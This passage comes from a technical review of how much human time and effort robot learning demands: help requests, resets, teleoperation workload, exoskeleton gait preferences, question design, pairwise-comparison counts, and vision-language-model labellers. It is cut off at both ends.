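| 0.5 | 4.4 | Asks for help |
| 1 | 8.8 | Asks for help |
| 2 | 17.6 | Tries again |
| 4 | 35.2 | Tries again |

The robot should stop asking for help and keep trying on its own once λ_h exceeds about 1.4. One way to set λ_h is to divide the person's wage by the value of the robot's time. If the person earns $20 an hour and the owner values an hour of the robot's time at $40, λ_h is 0.5 and the robot should ask. If the robot's time is worth only $10 an hour, λ_h is 2 and it should keep trying. The choice also depends on how far away the person is. If they have to come from another room and helping takes them a minute in total, that minute counts as 30 robot seconds even at λ_h = 0.5, and the robot should try again.

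On the real recordings, varying the weight on human time, λ_h, from 0.05 to 4 made no difference. The weight can only change behaviour where help would do some good, and the estimated benefit of help was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never triggered a request. A reset could improve little because failures didn't come in runs. Attempts to place the cube succeeded 8 times out of 13 straight after a failure, compared with 28 out of 47 overall.

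Telrandhe and Sharma also compared two simple rules on the real arm. The robot used 2.3 seconds of human time per success with no limit on retries, and 10.4 seconds when it had to ask for help after two failures in a row. This gap is weak evidence against the retry limit. According to the records, 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds went to cubes knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule, and only 0.8 went to stops that nobody needed to answer. The data come from five sessions with 51 minutes of robot time, and the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. The scheduler that uses the full cost vector has not yet run on the arm.

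### Human work behind reported autonomy

Records like these are rare, and Gao and colleagues argue that leaving out human effort makes robots look more autonomous than they are. They count resets, interventions, tool changes, takeovers and maintenance as work needed to run a robot, on top of the hours people spend on demonstrations beforehand. Two robots can have the same success rate even though one needs far more of this work. A robot that needs retries to succeed 90% of the time is also less capable than one that succeeds that often on the first attempt.

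This argument about accounting doesn't include an estimate of how much published figures are inflated, but a system described in the survey shows how inflation could arise. AutoEval, which tests robot arms automatically, ran about 850 trials in a day with three human interventions. Its developers first had to train one program to recognise success and another to reset the scene, each to better than 95%. Similarly, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 review of laboratory robots, warns that reporting only the hours a robot ran unattended can conceal the work of building the apparatus beforehand and confirming the results afterwards.

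Gao and colleagues also want every intervention rate reported with its denominator. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm needed five interventions under the rule with no retry limit, which is 0.11 per attempt, 0.14 per success, or about ten per hour of robot time. All three rates are correct, but a company would probably prefer to advertise the rate per attempt because it is the smallest number.

A single total for human effort combines different kinds of work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) distinguishes resets, labels, corrections and safety monitoring, and points out that a system that automates one may still need the others. The same minute of work can also serve more than one purpose. For example, a takeover that prevents an accident may also provide training data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording these roles separately to avoid counting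 the intervention more than once.

The same paper notes that takeovers can fall while total oversight rises. For example, a supervisor might spend 60 minutes a day on takeovers and 10 on labelling and audits. After an upgrade, takeovers might need only 20 minutes, but labelling and audits 60. A graph of takeover time would show a two-thirds reduction, although the supervisor would be working ten minutes longer each day.

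## What feedback costs in physical and mental effort

Guiding a robot arm and comparing clips for an hour each cost an employer the same if the wages are equal, but they tire people in different ways. Workload ratings such as the NASA-TLX can detect these differences.

### Guiding an arm by hand

A robot hand with several fingers is hard to operate remotely because the person has to direct the arm and the fingers at the same time. *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between the person's two hands. The left hand moves the arm by a handle, while a webcam tracks the right hand so that the robot's fingers can copy it. The arm's motors cancel out its weight, so the person feels little resistance.

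Ten first-time users tried the system, in which a person guides the arm by hand, on five short tasks, such as pulling a block out of a Jenga tower and unplugging a USB connector. They also tried TeleDex, in which the arm follows a smartphone that the person moves, and AnyTeleop, in which a camera tracks the person's arm and hand. On an adapted NASA-TLX, the average of the six scales was 2.01 for guiding the arm by hand, 3.08 for the phone and 3.81 for the camera.

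Guiding the robot by hand did worse only on physical demand, scoring 3.23 against 2.72 for the phone and 2.62 for the camera. Compared with the phone, it lowered mental demand from 3.19 to 1.77 and frustration from 2.79 to 1.47. A person using the phone has to work out how each movement in the air will move the robot and has to correct for delays, while a person holding the arm just puts it where it should go. Vanc and colleagues found the same trade-off between guiding an arm by hand and using a joystick.

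The overall score gives all six scales equal weight, although physical demand may matter far more to someone with a bad shoulder. On these averages, physical demand would have to make up about 73% of the score before guiding by hand scored worse than the phone, assuming equal weights for the other five scales. In the full NASA-TLX, its weight can't exceed a third, because a scale can be chosen in at most five of the fifteen paired comparisons. Guiding by hand could therefore score better on the questionnaire even for a person whose shoulder prevents them from doing it.

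Guiding by hand was also much faster. Each person had eleven minutes with each interface, and the group produced 481 successful demonstrations by hand (one every 14 seconds), 151 with the phone (one every 44 seconds) and 28 with the camera (one every four minutes). Someone who needed 50 demonstrations would spend about 11 minutes pushing an arm or 36 minutes moving a phone, so guiding by hand may well be less tiring overall, even though it is more strenuous. The ratings don't show whether this is true, because they compare the interfaces over equal amounts of time, not equal numbers of demonstrations.

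Participants in the experiment worked on a task for at most three minutes at a time, and the small arm carried only 0.75 kilograms. Kim and colleagues warn that larger arms may be less comfortable to guide and leave longer studies to future work. For an operator who repeats one task eight hours a day, like the coffee pourer at Encord, the mental demand might fade with practice while the physical demand builds up.

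### Walking before every answer

A preference query usually takes little physical effort, but it takes more when the robot is an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to help a person walk. The wearer has to take a short walk in each new gait to know how it feels.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced COSPAR, an algorithm for this problem. They used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints for people with impaired mobility. Other researchers had tuned exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer burns. But Atalante's wearers don't need to exert themselves, because it does the walking itself, so the team learned nothing about their preferences from measuring their energy use.

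If the wearer compared two new gaits each time, 20 walks would give ten answers. With COSPAR, the wearer can instead compare each gait with the one before it, so 20 walks give 19 answers. Comparing each gait with the previous two would give 37 answers but put more strain on memory. Tucker and colleagues note that users have difficulty remembering more than two trials at once, and the team settled for one earlier gait.

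After each walk, the wearer could also ask for a longer or shorter step. COSPAR records the request as another comparison, with the suggested gait preferred to the one just tried, even though nobody has walked in the suggested gait yet. In simulations, these suggestions improved the results in every setting the team tried. Three able-bodied people completed 20 trials each to find their preferred step length. Afterwards they ranked three gaits without knowing how the algorithm had scored them, and each person's ranking matched the algorithm's.

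A gait has many features besides step length, and COSPAR's calculations become intractable with five or more. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) addressed this with a successor called LineCoSpar. It draws a random line through the best gait found so far in the space of gait features, then picks the next gait from that line or from those the wearer has already tried or suggested. This avoids considering every combination of features.

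Six able-bodied people used LineCoSpar to tune six gait features over 30 trials. Each session took about two hours, half of it for setup, and produced at most 29 comparisons, so each one took about four minutes of the wearer's time, including setup. In a final check, the wearers preferred the tuned gait to a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons, although one person preferred it in only one of four.

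Wearers walked more than the figure of 30 trials suggests, because they could repeat a gait until they felt sure of their answer, and the repeats didn't count as trials. They could also report no preference, in which case LineCoSpar added nothing to its data, even though they had walked just as far.

Tuning Atalante took more of its wearers' time than their energy, but a wearer who supplies most of the power has more reason to want a short session. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton that adds force to the wearer's stride. Five healthy adults walked on a treadmill and compared 20 pairs of settings per tuning trial, followed by a short check. A trial took 20.6 minutes on average, or about 1.2 kilometres of walking at 1 metre per second. The best setting depends on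 walking speed, so the participants repeated the tuning at three speeds.

Participants had a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking, and the experiment took less than two hours a day. The breaks were meant to keep fatigue from affecting their choices. A tired person may want more help from the motors than a rested one, so without breaks the algorithm could tune the exoskeleton for a tired user.

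Liu and colleagues' algorithm also learned from walks that left the wearer with no preference. It counted one vote for each setting, which left its average estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty.

In their measurements, people walking at 1 metre per second used 6.0 watts per kilogram of body weight without the exoskeleton and 5.5 with its tuned assistance. The 20.6 minutes of walking needed for tuning therefore use roughly as much energy as the tuned exoskeleton saves in nearly four hours of walking. Making up for the tuning could take longer, because an untuned exoskeleton might have provided some of the same saving. The measurements also came from only two or three people. Still, four hours of walking is not much for someone who wears the device every day.

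The participants were 25 years old on average and already knew the device. Liu and colleagues point out that older people and patients in rehabilitation are particularly prone to fatigue in long sessions, so the same 20 comparisons could be much harder for them.

### When the best question is a hard one

Choosing between clips takes mental effort but no walking, and how much effort depends on the questions. A robot that selects questions only for information gain does not account for what the person was just thinking about.

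Suppose a household robot is learning to carry coffee past a laptop, hand over scissors and load a dishwasher. After it gets an answer about the laptop, it is most uncertain about the scissors, so it asks about those next, then the dishwasher, then the laptop again. Each question is the best one by the robot's calculation, but the person has to picture a different scene every time and remember what mattered in it. The same questions would probably be easier to answer if they were grouped by task.

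In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) challenged the usual claim that fewer questions mean less effort for the teacher. They argued that choosing questions purely for the robot's benefit can make the teacher slower or more likely to make mistakes, which lowers the quality of the training.

Errors can quickly cancel the advantage of an informative question. A question with two equally likely answers gives one bit of information if the person never makes a mistake, 0.53 bits if they answer wrongly 10% of the time, and 0.28 bits if they answer wrongly 20% of the time. A robot whose questions raise the error rate from 10% to 20% therefore needs almost twice as many answers to learn the same amount.

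Racca and colleagues compared three strategies for selecting a robot's questions. In the first, the robot asked about whatever it was most uncertain about. In the second, it considered the flow of the questions to try to minimise workload, and the third was a hybrid of the two. In a test with 26 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot, they found the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and the workload teachers experienced. Later methods include a question's difficulty in the formula used to select it.

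### A constant stream of questions

People also care about how often a robot asks questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use coloured paper shapes to teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. The teacher arranged two shapes on a table and told Simon whether they formed a house.

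Each person taught Simon in four sessions. In the first, Simon asked nothing. In the other three, it asked for a new arrangement after every label, only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, or only when the teacher invited questions. The teachers knew they didn't have to do what Simon asked.

Questions clearly helped the robot, Simon. Without them, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, because the others lost track of which combinations they had covered. But when Simon asked a question after every label, some people felt bombarded and less in control. When the teachers had to choose between the two less insistent ways of asking, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The other third preferred to leave the timing to Simon, which they found less effort.

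In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) later summarized this by saying that people do not enjoy a constant stream of questions. The ratings from 2010 are more mixed. People rated teaching with constant questions as the easiest of the four, and one explained that it was easy "because I didn't have to think". They also answered a larger share of the questions in that session than in the other two that included questions. Constant questions seem to make teaching less mentally demanding but also less pleasant, so a workload score alone would make them look like an improvement.

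The study's design makes it hard to be sure about these differences. Each way of asking always went with the same concept, and many people rated ease by how intuitive they found the concept. The session without questions also always came first, so people had more practice by the time Simon started asking. The differences in rated ease were not statistically significant.

Questions did not save the teachers significant time either. When Simon asked questions, people underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had identified the concept. Simon could have spared them that effort by telling them when it was done, even without asking better questions.

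In the 2012 study, Cakmak and Thomaz also timed three kinds of question. Eighteen people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink, and Simon asked each of them two questions about every skill. In the first kind, Simon performed a movement and asked whether it was right. In the second, it moved its arm to a starting point and asked for a demonstration from there. In the third, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

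| Question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 17.4 s |
| Can you show me from here? | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 31.4 s |
| Does this feature matter? | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 16.7 s |

A request for a demonstration took about seven times as long to answer as a request to judge a movement, but less than twice as long once the time spent watching Simon is included. Feature questions took the least time overall, but four of the 18 participants had trouble understanding one of the two feature questions and another had trouble with both, and the experimenter had to repeat them. One participant said that the feature question "actually made me think", whereas the judgement was obvious. Ten of the 18 chose the judgement as the easiest, although the differences in ease were again not statistically significant.

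### When giving the answer is hard work

Preference queries aren't physically easy for everyone, despite their reputation for requiring little more than the press of a button. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from causes such as stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, all of whom had limited use of their arms.

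The participants watched recordings of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a person. They said how fast it should move, how much distance it should keep and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person gave these preferences in three ways, in an order that varied between people: filling in a questionnaire that asked for a setting in each of seven situations, comparing pairs of settings, and commenting freely by speaking or typing. A language model then turned the comments into rules for the robot, such as slowing down when it approaches the user.

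| | Questionnaire | Pairwise comparison | Free comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | Stopped at 30 min | 6 min 16 s |
| Amount completed | All seven situations | About 41 of 153 comparisons | The whole task |
| Workload relative to free comments | Slightly lower for effort and frustration, higher for mental and physical demand | Higher on all six NASA-TLX scales | – |

Shankar and colleagues imposed the 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue. At 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The healthy walkers in the exoskeleton experiment took only slightly longer per comparison, about 50 seconds, although they had to feel each setting while walking on a treadmill.

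Giving free comments took two minutes longer than filling in the questionnaire, and average effort and frustration scores were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher scores to one participant who had done the pairwise comparisons immediately beforehand and was still exhausted. Without that participant, both averages were lower than the questionnaire's.

The explanation is plausible, but excluding a participant after seeing the results is risky when there are only ten. Fatigue from the comparisons could also have raised the questionnaire scores of people who filled it in next. The safest reading is that free comments and the questionnaire were about equally tiring, and both were far easier than half an hour of comparisons.

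The experiment put pairwise comparison at a disadvantage by using an exhaustive version that tries to cover every pair. A robot that selected its questions for information gain would need to ask fewer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even this approach requires too much effort from people with severe motor impairments, but they did not test it. They also could not compare the quality of the resulting robot behaviour, because nobody finished the comparisons.

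Free-form comments have an advantage that the ratings don't capture. People can comment on anything they see, whereas someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot skill. Participants could also choose how much effort to put in, and they used between 4 and 226 words. But all of them could speak or type, and people who can do neither reliably would need another form of input.

### Asking someone who is already busy

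People in these experiments had nothing to do except give feedback, whereas a worker beside a robot has a job to finish. Coroiu and colleagues made feedback a secondary task in their virtual-reality experiment. Participants sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop while a robot delivered and removed the crates. From time to time, they chose a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others.

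Of the 44 people in the analysis, 21 saw a prompt after every third crate and 23 opened the feedback window whenever they liked. The sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. Prompted participants gave 9.22 answers on average, compared with 5.24 for those who chose when to answer. The researchers found no credible difference between the groups in cognitive load or time per answer.

The conclusion that prompts give more data without additional human effort is stronger than the result allows. The estimated difference in cognitive load was −0.15 on a normalised scale, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.48, so prompts could have noticeably raised or lowered the load. Prompted participants also spent more time on feedback in total, because they gave more answers and the time per answer was similar.

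The additional answers were not especially useful either. After the session, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Unprompted answers matched the questionnaire responses more closely than prompted ones did. Prompted answers were positive 93% of the time, compared with 78% for unprompted ones. The prompts appeared just after the robot had delivered a crate, when people may have been in a favourable mood and may have stopped thinking about a near miss half a minute earlier.

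A rough calculation shows how fewer answers can provide more information. With prompts, 93% of answers were positive, so the robot could nearly always have guessed them, and each carried at most 0.37 bits. Without prompts, 78% were positive, and the maximum was 0.76 bits. Multiplying by the number of answers gives an upper limit of 3.4 bits per person with prompts and 4.0 without. The difference is small and the calculation treats all answers as independent, but it suggests that the prompts added no information to offset the interruptions.

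Letting people choose when to give feedback also has a drawback, because some never give any. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people for this reason. If all four were in the group without prompts, which seems likely, including them would lower that group's average from 5.24 to about 4.5 answers.

### What the NASA-TLX leaves out

The NASA-TLX measures how demanding people found a task, but not the effect on another task they had to interrupt. Coroiu and colleagues measured effort by cognitive load and by the time people spent in the feedback window, and neither shows how much the questions slowed the sorting. A person who looks up from a crate to answer also has to find their place again.

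In a hypothetical 15-minute sorting session, a robot asks a person nine questions. Each takes five seconds to answer, and the person needs another ten seconds to get back to work. The answers alone take 45 seconds, or 5% of the session, but with the recovery time the total is 135 seconds, or 15%. The person might still report a low workload because each question was easy. To measure the lost work, researchers would have to compare how much people sort with and without the questions.

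The loss is probably larger outside virtual reality. In the experiment, the feedback window opened in front of the participant, who answered with the controller they were holding. Coroiu and colleagues note that a worker at a physical station would have to switch from the objects to a screen, and that a robot in a busy factory might need a different signal to get the worker's attention.

A rating given at the end of a session also gives little information about when the work became tiring. A person may find the first 20 comparisons easy and the next 20 exhausting, but give one number for all 40. Fatigue can also carry over into the score for the next method, as it did for the exhausted participant in the paralysis study. Short ratings during the session would help show when fatigue set in, but they would add more interruptions.

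Fatigue over weeks is a larger gap in the evidence. Kim and colleagues tested each interface for eleven minutes per person, and Liu and colleagues kept their exoskeleton sessions under two hours a day. A household robot that asked five questions a day would ask 1,825 in a year. People might get used to this and answer almost without thinking, or they might start ignoring the robot after two weeks, and either could follow a low workload score on the first afternoon.

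People may also want fewer interruptions as they get to know a robot. The occupational therapists who reviewed Shankar and colleagues' rules noticed that the system would not reduce its announcements as the user became more comfortable, unless the user asked. Preferences about the task may change too. Tucker and colleagues expect that exoskeleton users may come to prefer different gaits over time. If so, they would have to repeat the walking and comparing.

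## How the number of pairwise comparisons grows

Repeating the comparisons can take an exoskeleton wearer a few minutes or many hours, depending on what the device has to learn from the answers.

### Pairs, rankings and favourites

Suppose a robot can make n different motions. Each can be compared with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of motions therefore produces about four times as many pairs.

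A full ranking takes fewer answers than comparing every pair, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C presumably prefers A to C, so the robot needn't ask about that pair. The n motions have n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). In the worst case, a two-way answer rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so k answers can single out one order from at most 2ᵏ. A full ranking therefore takes at least log₂(n!) answers, rounded up.

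Finding only the favourite takes n − 1 comparisons, for example in a knockout tournament. No method can do it with fewer, because every other motion has to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

At 10 seconds per comparison, the three goals take very different amounts of time:

| What the robot wants to know | 20 motions | 100 motions |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 comparisons, 0.53 hours | 4,950 comparisons, 13.75 hours |
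| A full ranking | At least 62, 0.17 hours | At least 525, 1.46 hours |
| The favourite | 19, 0.05 hours | 99, 0.28 hours |

Ten seconds per pair is a slightly low estimate for video. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), people compared recordings of a robot arm moving cans, and those with a plain side-by-side display took about 12 seconds per pair, excluding loading time. At that rate, one person would have needed nearly an hour and a half to compare all 435 pairs of the study's 30 motions. Each participant compared only 105 pairs.

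The 153 comparisons in Shankar and colleagues' study of people with paralysis equal the number of pairs among 18 options. At 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 take nearly two hours. A knockout among 18 options would take 17 comparisons and about 12 minutes.

### How much information an answer carries

A comparison yields at most one bit, the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person is right with probability p, the yield is

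1 − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, that is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits, as given earlier. Ranking 20 motions takes 61.1 bits, so it needs at least 115 such answers instead of 62. Ranking 100 motions needs nearly 1,000 instead of 525.

Mistakes also make the knockout tournament less reliable. With 20 motions, the true favourite has to win four or five rounds. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the favourite wins the tournament with a probability of 0.66 or 0.59, respectively. The 19 answers are therefore enough to identify it reliably only if the person never errs. Otherwise, the robot has to repeat some comparisons.

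### Why reward weights need fewer answers

A robot that learns the reward weights ω can compute the reward of any motion, including motions the person has never seen, so it doesn't have to place its motions in order one by one. Each answer to a comparison shows whether ω·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) is positive or negative. Geometrically, the difference between the two motions' features defines a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, and the answer shows which side the person's weights are on.

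Locating a weight to within one part in 16 takes about 4 bits. Four features therefore require about 16 bits, which means at least 16 perfect answers or about 30 answers that are right 90% of the time. Ten features require at least 40 perfect answers or about 75 at 90% accuracy. The number of answers needed grows with d × log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the precision, so halving ε adds one bit per weight. It does not depend on the number of motions.

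Real questions rarely split the possibilities evenly, so actual counts are higher. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) gave their software a pool of 500,000 possible questions for each of five simulated tasks. Simulated users answered 60 of them for tasks with three or four features, and 90 for a task with six. The team also asked ten people 150 questions about each of two tasks. The researchers judged by watching that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable throws at a basket.

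This saving depends on having the right features. If someone dislikes motor noise and no feature measures noise, the robot won't learn this preference, however many comparisons the person makes.

### Why neural reward models need more

A neural network can learn a reward directly from camera images, without a list of features. It must then learn which aspects of the images matter as well as how much, and it has far more parameters than a weighted sum of four features.

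Pairwise labels constrain the reward of each step only loosely. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person judges a whole segment of motion, while most training methods use step-by-step rewards. A three-step segment with rewards 2, 2 and 2 has the same total as one with 6, 0 and 0, so comparing totals can't show which step earned the reward. The robot's behaviour also changes as it trains. Early comparisons between aimless motions give little information about how to finish the task, so the robot has to keep asking for new ones.

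*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used 700 human comparisons for each standard simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. It also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, in less than an hour. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) needed only 50 comparisons for a backflip. Its robot explores on its own before the first comparison, and the software rescores old experience whenever the learned reward changes.

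Recent studies mostly use hundreds of human answers. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 239 to 325 pairs of videos for each of four tasks on a real arm, such as folding shorts and laying a table. Taranovic and colleagues collected 500 comparisons per task, 50 from each of ten people. 300 comparisons take an hour at 12 seconds each.

Some label budgets are much smaller. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* needed only 5 human labels to teach a real arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer. The software labeled another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs itself. But someone also used a keyboard to steer the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task, which surely took longer than providing the labels.

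When a study uses thousands of comparisons, a program usually labels them. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 pairs labelled by a scripted teacher, whereas the human-labelled dataset it borrows for a pen-handling task has 100 pairs. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on preference learning in robotics uses an oracle instead of people because of the cost.

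### More tasks and more people

An hour of comparisons may be acceptable once, but a household robot that does five tasks for four people has 20 combinations of task and person to learn. At 300 comparisons each, that is 6,000 answers, or 20 hours. Even with well-chosen features and only 60 answers per combination, the total is still four hours, and changes in taste would add more.

Pooling people's answers can reduce this total if they want the same thing. In Biyik and colleagues' driving task, the ten participants had very similar preferences, although two were more willing to accept near misses or collisions. In the throwing task, which had two baskets, some participants preferred the near one and others the far one. Pooled answers would teach a robot to drive in a way that suits most of them, but would conflict about which basket to aim for.

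### Asking more about each pair

People spend much of each comparison watching the videos, so asking several questions about the same pair can save time. Torne and colleagues let people compare a pair on separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene and damage. In a task where the robot puts toast on a plate, people chose the qualities themselves and gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs. Each answer took a little over half as long as choosing the better video overall, so together the answers took about as long as 800 such choices.

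The more detailed feedback saved time and also improved the robots' performance. Across the four real tasks, robots trained on it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 34% for robots trained on overall preferences. Torne and colleagues had collected about as many separate answers for both groups on three of the tasks, but doing so for the fourth, folding shorts, would have been impractical. It is hard to say which robot is better overall when one handles the toast with its fingers and the other uses a spatula but drops it.

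Rankings are another way to reuse what a person has watched. A ranking of five clips carries up to log₂(5!) ≈ 6.9 bits. The person still makes about seven comparisons in their head, but watches five clips instead of up to 14. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual formula for learning from rankings, treats a ranking as a series of noisy choices, first the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

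More comparisons per ranking don't guarantee a better robot. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared pairs with rankings of five images, using a vision-language model in place of a person. Each training run used 728 requests, which gave 728 comparisons with pairs and 7,280 with rankings, because each ranking of five implies ten comparisons. Yet average success over three simulated tasks was 55% with pairs and 54% with rankings. The ten comparisons overlap, and the model had to put all five images in order even when some looked almost the same. Results also varied widely between the five runs of each method, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either.

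A slider lets the person say how much better one motion is than another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used one with 21 positions, from strongly preferring one motion to strongly preferring the other. In a simulated driving task with ten features, they measured the alignment between the learned weights and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 questions, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice of "first", "second" or "about equal".

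People are less precise than the simulated drivers. For their user studies, Wilde and colleagues assumed a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation, so small differences in slider position mean little. Some people also push the slider to the end for a mild preference, and the robot has to learn this habit along with the weights. In two studies with 32 participants, slider answers still helped the robot predict further answers better than three-way choices did. But participants didn't rate the resulting motions significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. Wilde and colleagues consider the better learning worth the extra difficulty, but it may not be for someone who already finds comparisons tiring.

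### Batches and better displays

People spend part of each session waiting for the computer to choose the next question. Biyik and colleagues found that this took between 36 and 146 seconds when the computer chose questions one at a time, and about 3 seconds per question when it chose them in batches of ten. Over 60 questions in the driving task, the total wait falls from 36 minutes to about 3. Part of the difference arises because the slower method designed new motions for every question, while the faster one picked from the ready-made pool.

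A batch has the disadvantage that the computer must choose all ten questions before it gets any answers. If it takes the ten most informative questions, many will be near-copies, and one answer will make the others almost pointless. The batch therefore has to be varied as well as informative. The method that did best on four of the five tasks scores each batch by the volume its questions span, which is close to zero when two of them are nearly identical. A simpler method did best on the fifth. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten are left.

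Including 10 seconds for the answer, a driving question takes about 46 seconds when the computer chooses questions one at a time and 13 seconds when it chooses them in batches. Batches could therefore require three and a half times as many questions before the session became longer, but the person would have to answer them all. If a household robot can compute overnight, its owner doesn't have to sit through the wait, and choosing one question at a time may be easier on the owner because it requires fewer answers.

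A better display can improve people's answers. In an early trial by Lyu and colleagues, participants overlooked details, struggled to settle on criteria and got tired. One called the work "incredibly tedious". The team then built an interface that marks collisions and other key moments, shows how unusual each motion is, and starts with pairs that differ clearly. They compared it with the plain display, using 21 people in each group. Participants using the new interface gave the same answer to repeated pairs 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the plain display. They also found the work less boring, but cognitive load did not differ significantly between the groups.

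However, they took about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. If errors are random, these consistency rates mean that about 94% and 88% of answers were right, which gives 0.68 and 0.47 bits per answer. That comes to 2.5 bits per minute with the new interface and 2.4 with the old one. The new interface hardly speeds up learning, but it lets the robot learn the same amount from about 30% fewer answers.

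Simplifying the question can save more time. In *ARM* (2026), five annotators tested two ways to label recordings of robots. They labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift when they chose among three labels, compared with 100 when they marked where each subtask began and ended. The faster method still took almost two minutes per sample.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can compare images at any hour without tiring, but it isn't necessarily faster or cheaper than a person. In simulation, Wu and colleagues ran a large model on their own hardware, and each query took about 30 seconds. With randomly chosen pairs, the model declined to answer 55.5% of the time, and training a robot to open a drawer in 30% of attempts took 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours. Predicting which pairs the model could answer reduced the total to 960 queries and 9.1 hours.

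If each query occupied all eight of the team's graphics processors, at an assumed $1 per processor-hour, it would cost about 7 cents, and each usable label from random pairs would cost about 15 cents. A person paid $20 an hour who answers in 12 seconds costs about 7 cents per label. Smaller models are much cheaper. Wu and colleagues used one for their experiments on a real robot arm, where it answered 500 to 720 queries per task. Katkuri and colleagues had no success with a similar small model in preliminary tests and paid for a commercial one.

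Replacing the person who answers the comparisons doesn't always remove the need for a person. In the real-arm experiments, someone put the object back by hand after every episode, about 364 times for the drawer task. Each episode lasted just under a minute, and the robot needed about two comparisons per episode. The person resetting the object could probably have answered them while waiting for the next reset.

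The accuracy of these labels depends on how different the images are. For pairs of frames from the same recording, five models averaged 92.3% accuracy when they answered. For frames no more than five steps apart, they declined to answer 76% of the time and were right in only 61.5% of the remaining cases. The order of the images can matter too. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small models on each pair in both orders, and at least 80% of the answers favoured the second image. The models must therefore have contradicted themselves on at least 60% of the pairs, which limits their accuracy to about 70%. Wu and colleagues largely removed this bias by having the model describe each option separately before comparing them.

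Both studies measured accuracy against task progress rather than people's opinions. Agreement with people would be harder to define because people disagree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six people compared videos of two robot controllers on two tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.45 on one task and 0.37 on the other, so no single set of labels could match all six.

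The prompts usually don't concern taste. For the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues told the model to prefer the image in which the drawer is farther open, which most people could agree on. But people can disagree about whether coffee may pass close to a laptop. In the earlier example, A prefers the direct path and B prefers the detour. A model given only the task and the two paths can't tell A from B, so any path it picks is wrong for one of them. B could describe the preference in the prompt, and the model could then apply it to thousands of pairs, but B would first have to notice that the laptop matters and put that into words.

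## Choosing questions by their value minus their cost

When only the owner can answer a question, the robot should ask one that is worth answering. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate. At first it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one the person prefers. It asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a reliable answer would rule out half the speeds. But nobody can tell these two speeds apart.

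### When the best question is the same motion twice

Volume removal, the selection rule behind the greedy guarantee in the section on oracles, leads to questions like this. Let p be the probability, averaged over the robot's belief, that the person picks the first motion. That choice leaves a share p of the volume and removes 1 − p, while the other choice removes p. The expected amount removed is

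p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

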